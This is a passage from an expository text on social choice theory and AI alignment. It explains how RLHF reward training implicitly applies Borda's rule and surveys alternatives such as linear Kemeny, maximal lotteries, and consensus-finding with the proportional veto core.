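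The simplest distance-based rule chooses the consistent numbers with the smallest total difference from everyone's answers. In this example it chooses 200, 1.5 and 300, with a total difference of 602.5. It keeps the medians for forest and changes the value of petrol measured in waste, because the forest numbers are large and adjusting them would add more to the total difference.

But that depends on the units. If we measure forest in square centimetres, the forest numbers shrink by a factor of 10,000, and the rule chooses 0.015, 2 and 0.03. A gallon of petrol is now as bad as two bags of waste instead of one and a half, even though only the unit for forest has changed. Expressing petrol and waste in terms of forest, instead of the other way round, causes a similar problem.

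Conitzer and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two numbers as the difference between their logarithms. On this scale, 100 is as far from 200 as 200 is from 400, because both pairs differ by a factor of two. Changing the units multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same.

Among rules that add up distances over people and pairs of activities, with each distance of the form |g(x) − g(y)|, only the logarithmic rule always picks the median for a single pair of activities and makes the distance on each pair independent of its units. The second requirement means that, for each k, g(kx) − g(x) must be the same for every x. Among functions that always rise or always fall, only the logarithm (or a multiple of it, plus a constant) meets this condition.

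Since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying factors, we can apply the rule to the example by hand. A forest–petrol value of 200 differs from the three answers by factors of 2, 1.5 and 1, whose product is 3. Doing this for all three columns gives:

| Forest in petrol | Petrol in waste | Forest in waste | Product of all factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 300 | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 |
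| 150 | 2 | 300 | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 6 × 3 × 4.5 = 81 |

The lowest possible product is 36, shared by the top three rows and every consistent set of numbers between them. Ann's own answers, in the bottom row, give a much higher product. The tie includes both results of the simpler rule, so the choice of units no longer decides between them, but the method has no other way to choose.

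Again, a larger group can settle the matter. Suppose four people answer like Ann, three like Bob and two like Cleo. The medians are still 200, 2 and 300. To make them consistent, the group has to lower the forest–petrol value, lower the petrol–waste value or raise the forest–waste value. Lowering the forest–petrol value moves it away from five people's answers and towards four. Lowering the petrol–waste value moves it away from six and towards three, and raising the forest–waste value moves it away from seven and towards two. Changing the forest–petrol value therefore adds the least total distance from people's answers, and the result is 150, 2 and 300.

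Unlike Kemeny's rule, the logarithmic rule is easy to compute even with many options. Each activity gets a single score on the logarithmic scale, and the difference between two scores gives the trade-off, so the results are consistent. A standard linear program finds the best scores. In simulations, a faster method that adjusts one activity at a time did about as well, though it can stop at a worse answer.

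Conitzer and colleagues also show that each of their rules gives the most likely truth under some model of people's errors. But they doubt that there is an objective answer to how much petrol is as bad as a bag of waste, so this result only weakly supports the rule here. Because people may find it hard to name exact numbers, they suggest asking for ranges and combining the lower and upper limits separately. How people might misreport their values to influence the result remains an open question.

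The objection about dividing up questions applies here too. Suppose the questionnaire asks the nine people separately about oak, beech, pine and birch forest, and everyone gives the same answers for all four. Lowering the four forest–petrol values now adds four times as much distance as before, so the closest consensus lowers the petrol–waste value from 2 to 1.5, even though nobody has changed their mind about petrol or waste. Dividing the original weight among the four kinds of forest would prevent this, but if people valued two forests slightly differently, the group would again have to decide how far to count them as one.

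## Which aggregation rule does training an AI on human comparisons apply?

People disagree about what makes a good answer from a language model, but developers usually train one model for everybody. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and human annotators say which of two they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, or reward, that predicts these choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high rewards, but penalises it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

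The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that somebody prefers answer y to answer z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r(y) is the reward of y. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely. It does so by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which adds up −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

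The procedure treats the rewards as a fact about the answers, which annotators report with random errors. But if annotators disagree because they have different values, the rewards still rank the answers in a single order, so the procedure must settle the disagreement even though nobody designed it as an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the procedure implicitly uses Borda's rule.

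### Why the rewards follow Borda scores

Take one prompt with a fixed list of answers. Suppose the annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and often enough that the data show the true share of people who prefer each answer in the pair. Suppose also that the reward model can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.

Let s(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss on the pair y and z changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − s(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum, these rates add up to zero over all the rivals of y, so

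Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ s(y, z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y divided by the number of voters. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y had a tied contest with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the answers z, including y. The function f is the same for every answer and always rises with t, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

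Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the theorem with five people's favourite colours, and their example is Profile 1 (three abc voters, two bca voters) under other names. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set the reward of c to 0. The fitted rewards are then about 1.55 for b and 1.24 for a, although a majority prefers a to b. The fitted model gets all three pairs wrong:

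| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

Its errors cancel out for each answer. The predicted shares add up to the same totals as the actual ones, 120% for a and 140% for b. No set of rewards could match all three rows, even with more data, because an answer that always beats c should also do much better against a than c does.

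The last stage of training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the earlier model is weaker. If a, b and c were equally likely before, then with β = 1 the model gives b 51% of the time, a 38% and c 11%. With β = 10, it gives b more than 95% of the time, although three out of five people would have preferred a.

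### The closest consensus, under ideal conditions

Borda's rule elects the option that needs the fewest swaps to become everyone's first choice, so the answer with the highest reward is also the closest to unanimity in this sense. Developers who train on comparisons may therefore be choosing the closest consensus without having picked a consensus class or a distance.

Whether Borda's rule is a good choice depends on the case. Halpern and colleagues say that it favours answers that no group strongly objects to. They also report the common complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

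The distance interpretation also requires that every pair be compared equally often. If the two answers in each comparison are drawn at random, and some answers are more likely to be drawn than others, the theorem still holds, but a win over a common answer counts for more than a win over a rare one. In Profile 1, b has the higher reward only if c makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Below that, the unanimous preference for b over c counts for too little, and a has the higher reward. Training still minimises a kind of distance, but the distance added by moving an answer past c depends on how often c is drawn.

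Developers sometimes collect several votes on a pair, keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise, which can change the aggregation rule. In Profile 1, the remaining labels rank a over b and c, and b over c, so a gets the highest reward. Because these labels no longer conflict, the gaps between rewards would grow without limit unless training also penalised large rewards. In general, fitting rewards to majority labels gives Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters), each answer wins one contest, so all three get the same reward, whereas fitting to all the votes would give a and b equal rewards and c a lower one.

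So whether training follows Borda's rule or Condorcet's can depend on whether someone cleaned the labels first. Collecting a single label per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF selects the Condorcet winner in this case. But one label is a small sample. In Profile 1, there is a two-in-five chance that the one person who compares a with b prefers b.

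### Counting the same answer several times

Adding near-copies of an option can change the result under Borda's rule, and language models often produce near-copies. If a developer samples ten answers to a prompt, six may make the same point in slightly different words, and that number depends on how the model writes rather than on what people want.

Suppose the answers in Profile 1 also include three paraphrases of b. Annotators find all four versions equally good, so each wins half the time against the others, and the paraphrases do as well against a and c as b does. Answer b now has shares of 0.4 against a, 0.5 against each paraphrase and 1 against c, for a total of 2.9. Answer a has 0.6 against each of its five rivals, for a total of 3. Adding the paraphrases of b therefore makes a overtake b.

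A copy that is slightly worse than the original can have the opposite effect, just as c helps b in Profile 1.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method isn't robust to near-copies of answers, even when it includes a penalty on large rewards. They propose giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. Removing exact duplicates from the data is easy, but to discount near-copies, a developer must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as one.

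### Overruling everyone

Borda's rule satisfies the Pareto condition, so if everyone prefers y to z, the fitted reward of y is higher. This result depends on being able to set each answer's score independently. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the answers, and changing one reward changes others.

Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the annotators also judge answers by weighted sums. They prove that training can give one answer a higher reward than another even when every annotator prefers the other. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and many other loss functions.

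In a version of their construction, answers differ in detail and warmth. Three annotators value both equally, while the other two want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Three annotators' value | Two annotators' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three people rank the answers xyz and two rank them zyx. If each answer's score can be set freely, the best rewards for x, y and z are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The reward model can match them exactly by giving detail a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of 0.

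We now add a near-copy of each answer. The copies of x and y have 0.01 less detail than the originals. The copy of z has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth, which makes it better than z by 0.01 for all five annotators. After training on all six answers, the reward model's weights are about 0.26 for detail and 0.02 for warmth, so it scores the copy of z slightly below z, although all five annotators prefer the copy.

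The reward model has only two weights to adjust, and the comparisons between very different answers largely determine both. Fitting the tiny difference between z and its copy correctly would reduce the loss on that pair by less than it would increase the loss on others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes this failure to a limited budget for the rewards. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between its rewards in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Frequent comparisons and those between very different answers then have the most influence on the weights. If the size of the weights is explicitly limited, the same failure can occur with a single annotator.

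The failure can still occur with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their polynomial examples need more answers as the degree rises, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A model flexible enough to score each answer freely would avoid the failure on those answers. Replacing the votes with majority labels doesn't help either. Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule based only on which answer wins each pair can overrule a unanimous preference.

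These results show that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. In the example, the reward model errs only on two nearly identical answers, which may do little harm. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxic language. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

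### Comparisons hide how much people care

Someone who compares two answers says which is better but not by how much. If everybody has the same preferences, the share of people who choose each answer indicates the size of the difference, because in the Bradley–Terry model people choose more consistently when the difference is larger. This doesn't work if people's preferences differ.

Suppose everyone in a population is indifferent between y and z, so their choices split evenly. In a second population, a quarter of the people prefer y by 10 units and almost always choose it. The rest prefer z by 0.69 units and choose it two thirds of the time. The share choosing y is 25% plus a third of 75%, which is again 50%. Both populations produce the same data, but in the second, y is better by about 2 units on average. If that quarter preferred y by 20 units instead, the average advantage would be about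 4.5 units and the share would still be 50%.

This happens because σ flattens out. Once people almost always choose y, caring twice as much hardly changes their choices. If the chance of choosing y rose linearly with the difference in utility, we could work out the average difference from the shares, but Halpern and colleagues note that any other curve allows cases like this one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang bound the distortion of RLHF, the worst-case ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare RLHF achieves. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses y over z with probability σ(η × the difference in utility), where a larger η means that people choose more reliably. If training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the distortion grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². No method that sees one comparison per annotator can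 guarantee a distortion much below η/2. The guarantee gets worse as annotators choose more reliably because the randomness in their choices is the only information about how strong their preferences are.

### Should developers treat training as an election?

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer, to catch more factual mistakes, and to win broader acceptance. They illustrate the importance of the rule with 23 voters:

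| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | ABC |
| 4 | ACB |
| 9 | BCA |
| 4 | CAB |
| 2 | CBA |

Single transferable vote elects A, ranked pairs (which drops the weakest majority in the cycle) elects B, and Borda's rule elects C. If these were answers to a prompt, ordinary reward training would favour C, which only six of the 23 rank first. Developers could defend that choice, but only if they knew they had made it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) similarly argues that training methods adopt Borda's rule even when their designers mean to stay neutral. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) criticises RLHF for largely avoiding the question of how to reconcile people's preferences.

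Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn that AI training differs from elections in ways that affect what the classic theorems mean for it. Voters can usually consider all the candidates, but annotators see only a few pairs from a practically endless supply of answers, and the reward model has to extend their judgements to new prompts and new people. A rule that works well for the answers in the data may therefore give bad results on the rest.

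A more basic objection is that much of the disagreement is noise. If all annotators shared one set of rewards and erred as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the better answer would win a majority in every pair. With enough data, Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules would all give the same ranking, so the choice between them wouldn't matter. The assumption is probably close to true when one answer is plainly better. Developers can check it by comparing the shares the model predicts with the actual ones, as in the table for Profile 1. Large gaps that persist with more data mean that the annotators aren't reporting a single set of rewards with independent errors.

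Annotators can disagree without having different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations aren't preferences. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and give different answers months later or when the wording changes. Some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive, so they seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

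This is a good reason to check the votes before counting them, but a poor defence of current practice, because the inconsistency pushed ratings in one direction, and such errors don't cancel out when more people vote. Removing inconsistent annotators also changes whose views count, and some annotators may be inconsistent because the question is hard. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreements are genuine. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement can reflect different values or an ambiguous question, and that taking the majority's label can under-represent some social groups.

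As with the hospital committee, errors and differences in values need different remedies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators may prefer a fluent answer that is wrong, and that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long. Fact-checking can correct the annotators' error but can't settle the users' disagreement.

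## Can AI systems be trained towards a closest consensus instead?

A developer who wants the closest consensus could try to train a reward model with Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the annotators' rankings. But a reward model can't produce every ranking. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and three answers differ only in length. The reward can then be highest for the longest or the shortest answer, but never for the middle one. Ge and colleagues therefore define linear Kemeny, which picks the closest ranking that some set of weights can produce.

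Linear Kemeny keeps two strengths of the original rule. It returns a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever some set of weights produces one, and it satisfies reinforcement for rankings. But it can violate the Pareto condition by placing one alternative above another that everyone prefers, because swapping the two may give a ranking that no set of weights produces.

Ge and colleagues show this with six annotators and 20 answers in seven groups. All annotators agree on the order of the groups, and the order within each group depends on two of the seven weights. In the first group, answer 1 ranks above answer 2 if the first weight is larger than the second. In the second group, three answers have their usual order if the second weight is larger than the third, and the reverse order otherwise. This continues to the seventh group, which compares the seventh weight with the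 first. No weights give the usual order in all seven groups, because the first weight would have to be larger than itself. The reward must therefore reverse at least one group:

- All six annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, so reversing the first group adds 6 to the total distance.
- In every other group, five annotators have the usual order and one has the reverse. Reversing such a group contradicts five people on three pairs and satisfies one person on three pairs, so it adds 15 − 3 = 12.

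Linear Kemeny reverses the first group and puts answer 2 on top, although everybody ranks answer 1 first. It overrides this unanimous preference because the preference concerns only one pair.

One could exclude rankings that overrule a unanimous preference, but then the rule violates reinforcement. With this restriction, the six annotators' own rankings tie for closest. In a second group of three annotators, two share the first annotator's ranking and one prefers answer 2 to answer 1. This group's closest ranking is also the first annotator's. But when the two groups merge, the preference for answer 1 over answer 2 is no longer unanimous, so rankings that reverse it are allowed again. The merged group's closest ranking ranks answer 2 first, although eight of the nine annotators rank answer 1 first.

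### Filling the ranking from the top

Ge and colleagues prefer a rule of their own, leximax Copeland subject to the Pareto condition. It works in four steps:

1. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority.
2. Exclude every ranking that overrules a unanimous preference.
3. Among the answers that some remaining ranking puts first, give first place to the one with the most wins.
4. Keep that answer in first place, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the ranking.

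For example, suppose seven answers have marks for clarity, detail and warmth. Three specialists each have a mark of 1 for a different quality and 0 for the others, three bad answers each have −1 for a different quality and 0 for the others, and an all-rounder has ¼ for everything. Each of three annotators cares mainly about a different quality, and ranks the specialist in that quality first and the all-rounder second. The all-rounder therefore beats every other answer by majority vote. But its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is less than the size of the largest weight, so one of the other answers always gets a higher reward. If the annotators who care most about detail and warmth both care second most about clarity, the specialist in clarity has the next most wins, so the rule puts it first and the all-rounder second. Linear Kemeny returns the same ranking.

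The three rules have these properties:

| | Pareto condition | Follows consistent majorities if some weights can | Ranks a majority's first choice first | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Kemeny | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to Pareto | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under leximax Copeland subject to Pareto, the top answer also stays first if somebody moves it up their ballot. The rule is much easier to compute than Kemeny's, since it needs only a series of small linear programs. But it doesn't minimise a distance, and it gives first place absolute priority over everything below. It also assumes that, for each annotator, some set of weights would produce their ranking. Without that assumption, there may be no ranking left after the second step. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical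 and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training methods.

### Changing the fit or the data

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop this assumption by adding a separate bonus or penalty to each answer's reward. Large enough adjustments can produce any ranking. They use a linear program to find the smallest total adjustment that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and every majority preference, except the majority preferences that must be ignored to break cycles.

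A new answer has no adjustment of its own, so the developer can use only the weights, which may be poor even when the adjustments are small. In one example, four answers have a single feature with the values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. The adjustments are smallest when the weight is negative, but without them a negative weight gets four of the six pairs wrong, compared with two for a positive weight. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalises the weights for the pairs they get wrong.

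Ideally, the second program would find the weights that reverse the fewest pairs. The number of reversed pairs is a swap distance, but it measures disagreement with the majorities instead of with the annotators, so a 3–2 majority counts as much as a unanimous preference. Kemeny's rule would count the unanimous preference five times as much. Finding the exact minimum is too slow, so the program approximates it.

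Nasipuri and colleagues tested both programs on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They drew 500 groups at a time, described each statement with 768 numbers, and counted how often the fitted weights reversed a group's preference:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second program | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
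| First program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

These errors were measured on the same pairs that the programs used to find the weights. With 768 weights and only 2,000 statements, a method can fit many pairs without learning anything that applies to new statements. The comparison also favours the programs because they aim to match majorities, while Bradley–Terry training counts every vote. The column for unanimous pairs gives a fairer comparison, and the difference there is less than two percentage points.

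Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training but change which answers are compared. In the previous section's example with detail and warmth, the reward model ranked answers against every annotator's preference because most comparisons were between answers that differed mainly in detail. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can't happen with a linear reward if at least two annotators have different priorities and the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. The guarantee also covers answers that nobody has compared.

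With such even data, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the size of the reward's weights and on how closely their direction matches that of the annotator's own weights. If the reward's weights overrule a unanimous preference, tilting them towards the direction everybody prefers, without changing their size, brings them closer to every annotator's weights. This lowers every annotator's contribution to the loss, so the original weights didn't minimise the loss.

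A developer can make all the differences equally long by rescaling them, but it is hard to cover every direction evenly when answers have hundreds of features. Even with perfect coverage, the reward can go against a consistent set of majorities. The theorem is more useful for deciding which comparisons to collect, since it suggests adding pairs that differ in ways the existing data rarely cover.

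### Mixing answers instead of ranking them

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't have to produce a ranking. As in randomised elections, it can instead aim for a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to answers so that no single answer or other mixture of answers is preferred to it on average.

In Profile 2 (four abc voters, three bca voters, two cab voters), a beats b by 3 votes, b beats c by 5, and c beats a by 1. Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the probabilities. In a cycle of three options, the lottery has to tie with each of them on average:

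- against a: p(c) − 3p(b) = 0
- against b: 3p(a) − 5p(c) = 0
- against c: 5p(b) − p(a) = 0

So p(a) is five times p(b), and p(c) is three times p(b), which makes the probabilities 5/9 for a, 3/9 for c and 1/9 for b, as stated earlier. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a bigger victory for b over c would raise a's probability, because it would weaken c, the only option that beats a. Ordinary reward training gives c the lowest reward, so a model trained that way, with only a weak penalty for drifting from the earlier model, would almost never produce c.

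Maximal lotteries don't minimise a distance to a consensus, and they produce a compromise only when there is no Condorcet winner. In Profile 1 (three abc voters, two bca voters), the lottery always gives a, which two of the five voters rank last. Halpern and colleagues add that exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but near-copies can, however similar they are.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. A preference model estimates what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Training then looks for a language model whose answers people would prefer to any other model's at least half the time. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers train the model against versions of itself, which only approximates this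 solution.

The lottery has a better welfare guarantee than standard training. In the previous section's setting, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a larger η means that people choose more reliably. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved that when η is large, the best possible welfare is at most about η/2 times the lottery's. This is the best ratio that any method can guarantee if it sees one comparison per annotator. The worst-case ratio for standard training without a penalty is at least about twice as large.

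The bound of η/2 takes only a few steps to derive. Let u be a person's utility for the lottery's answer and v their utility for the best answer. Because the curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼, and flattens out on both sides,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (η/4)u − Bv, where B = σ(η) − ½.

The left-hand side is the person's chance of choosing the lottery's answer, minus one half. Its average over people and answers is at least zero by the definition of the lottery, so the average of v is at most η/(4B) times the average of u. B is almost ½ when η is large. With η = 20, for example, people choose the better of two answers 88% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, and the best answer provides at most ten times the lottery's welfare. If training penalises drift, the same guarantee holds relative to the best model that drifts no further.

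This is still a worst case, and it protects the average person rather than minorities. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that trains several reward models whose combined choices match the shares of people who prefer each answer. In Profile 1, one such set has a model that ranks abc, used 60% of the time, and another that ranks bca, used 40% of the time. The minority would then get its favourite answer 40% of the time.

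Squaring the distances would also give minorities more influence, but it requires knowing which preferences belong to the same person. Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries need only the share of people who prefer each option in a pair, so one comparison per annotator is enough if there are many annotators. Such data can't distinguish an indifferent population from two opposed groups, but Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under some assumptions about people's utilities.

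### Letting models of people vote

Nobody can rank all the answers a language model might give. Ge and colleagues suggest using a few of each annotator's comparisons to predict their full ranking, then applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Holding a vote among models of individual people is usually called virtual democracy. This approach makes it possible to use rules such as Kemeny's, but some of the predicted rankings will be wrong, and these errors affect some rules more than others.

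Suppose a large electorate has the same proportions as Profile 1, and the predictions follow the Mallows model with φ = ½, so each swap away from a person's true ranking halves the probability. For someone whose true ranking is abc, the prediction puts a above b two thirds of the time, but a above c 76% of the time, because options that are further apart are harder to mix up. The shares of voters then become:

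| Pair | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 49.5% |
| a over c | 60% | 59% |
| b over c | 100% | 67% |

The predicted Condorcet winner is b instead of a. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules therefore return bac when the true ballots would give abc, and adding voters makes this mistake more likely. The bca voters' preference for b over a is preserved more often in the predicted ballots than the abc voters' preference for a over b, because b and a are two places apart on the bca ballots but adjacent on the abc ballots.

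Borda's rule elects b, as it would with the true ballots. With three options, these errors change the expected points for a person's first, second and third choices from 2, 1 and 0 to about 1.43, 1 and 0.57. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the totals stays the same.

This doesn't make Borda's rule safer against every kind of error. If a prediction were equally likely to be wrong about any pair, and right more than half the time, majorities would shrink but never reverse. If the models predicted one group's preferences worse than another's, any rule could go wrong. A developer could check for this by asking some of the people to vote directly.

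### Searching for common ground

Some systems look for one statement that many people can accept. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues published early work on using AI to find consensus. The best-known later system is the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024. It produced the data that Nasipuri and colleagues used. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a group write down their opinions, and a language model turns these into 16 possible group statements. A model of each member ranks the 16, and Schulze's voting rule picks the winner. After the system finds four winners this way, the members themselves rank them, and Schulze's rule picks the final statement.

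Tessler and colleagues found that, on average, members' views moved closer together and minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements. The voting rule doesn't guarantee either result. Schulze's rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion, so a narrow majority can override everyone else.

Online platforms such as Polis, where users rate each other's statements, promote statements that have high approval in every cluster of users. This protects the clusters that the platform identifies, but not other minorities.

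Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee for every group, so they use the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if the statements that all its members prefer to it make up more than 70% of what the language model would write. In general, for a coalition with a share t of the voters, the preferred statements must make up more than 1 − t. The core contains the statements that no coalition can block. Like Schulze's rule, it doesn't use a distance between rankings.

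In Profile 1, suppose the language model writes a, b and c equally often. The two bca voters can block a, because they prefer b and c to it. Those make up two thirds of the statements, and two voters need more than 60%. All five voters can block c, because they all prefer b to it. Nobody can block b, because the three abc voters prefer only a to it, which is a third of the statements, and they would need more than 40%. The only common ground is b, which is also Borda's choice.

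With infinitely many possible statements, a coalition might be able to block them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore require a coalition to have a further share ε of the statements before it can block any. They propose having the language model write many statements, then having randomly chosen voters take turns striking out their least favourite until one is left.

The guarantee requires a lot of work from voters, though. With ε = 0.1, 30 statements are enough for a 95% chance of including an acceptable one. But finding an acceptable one with the same confidence takes about 10,800 statements under Chooi and colleagues' formula. The first voter would have to read all of them, and if voters could only compare two statements at a time, the procedure would take about 58 million comparisons. In the worst case, the work grows with 1/ε² for any method, so for a small ε, models of the voters would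 probably have to do most of the voting.

In Chooi and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT wrote the statements and supplied the preferences of imaginary people. The procedure found statements that came close to the ideal of ε = 0, while Schulze's rule and plurality sometimes chose statements that were much easier to block. Statements that a language model wrote as common ground also did well, but only if the model was properly tuned to the population. The experiments don't show whether real people would accept the results.

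The core also depends on how often the language model writes each statement. Chooi and colleagues consider this an advantage. If 99% of the statements are neutral summaries and 1% insult a minority, even a very small minority can block the insults, whereas under Schulze's rule a slight majority could choose an insult. But in Profile 1, the two bca voters can block a only if the model writes it less than 40% of the time. If the model writes a more than 40% of the time, the three abc voters can block b, and a becomes the common ground. Chooi and colleagues accept that the voters must find the mix of statements broadly acceptable, so a group would have to agree on the language model before it could rely on the result.
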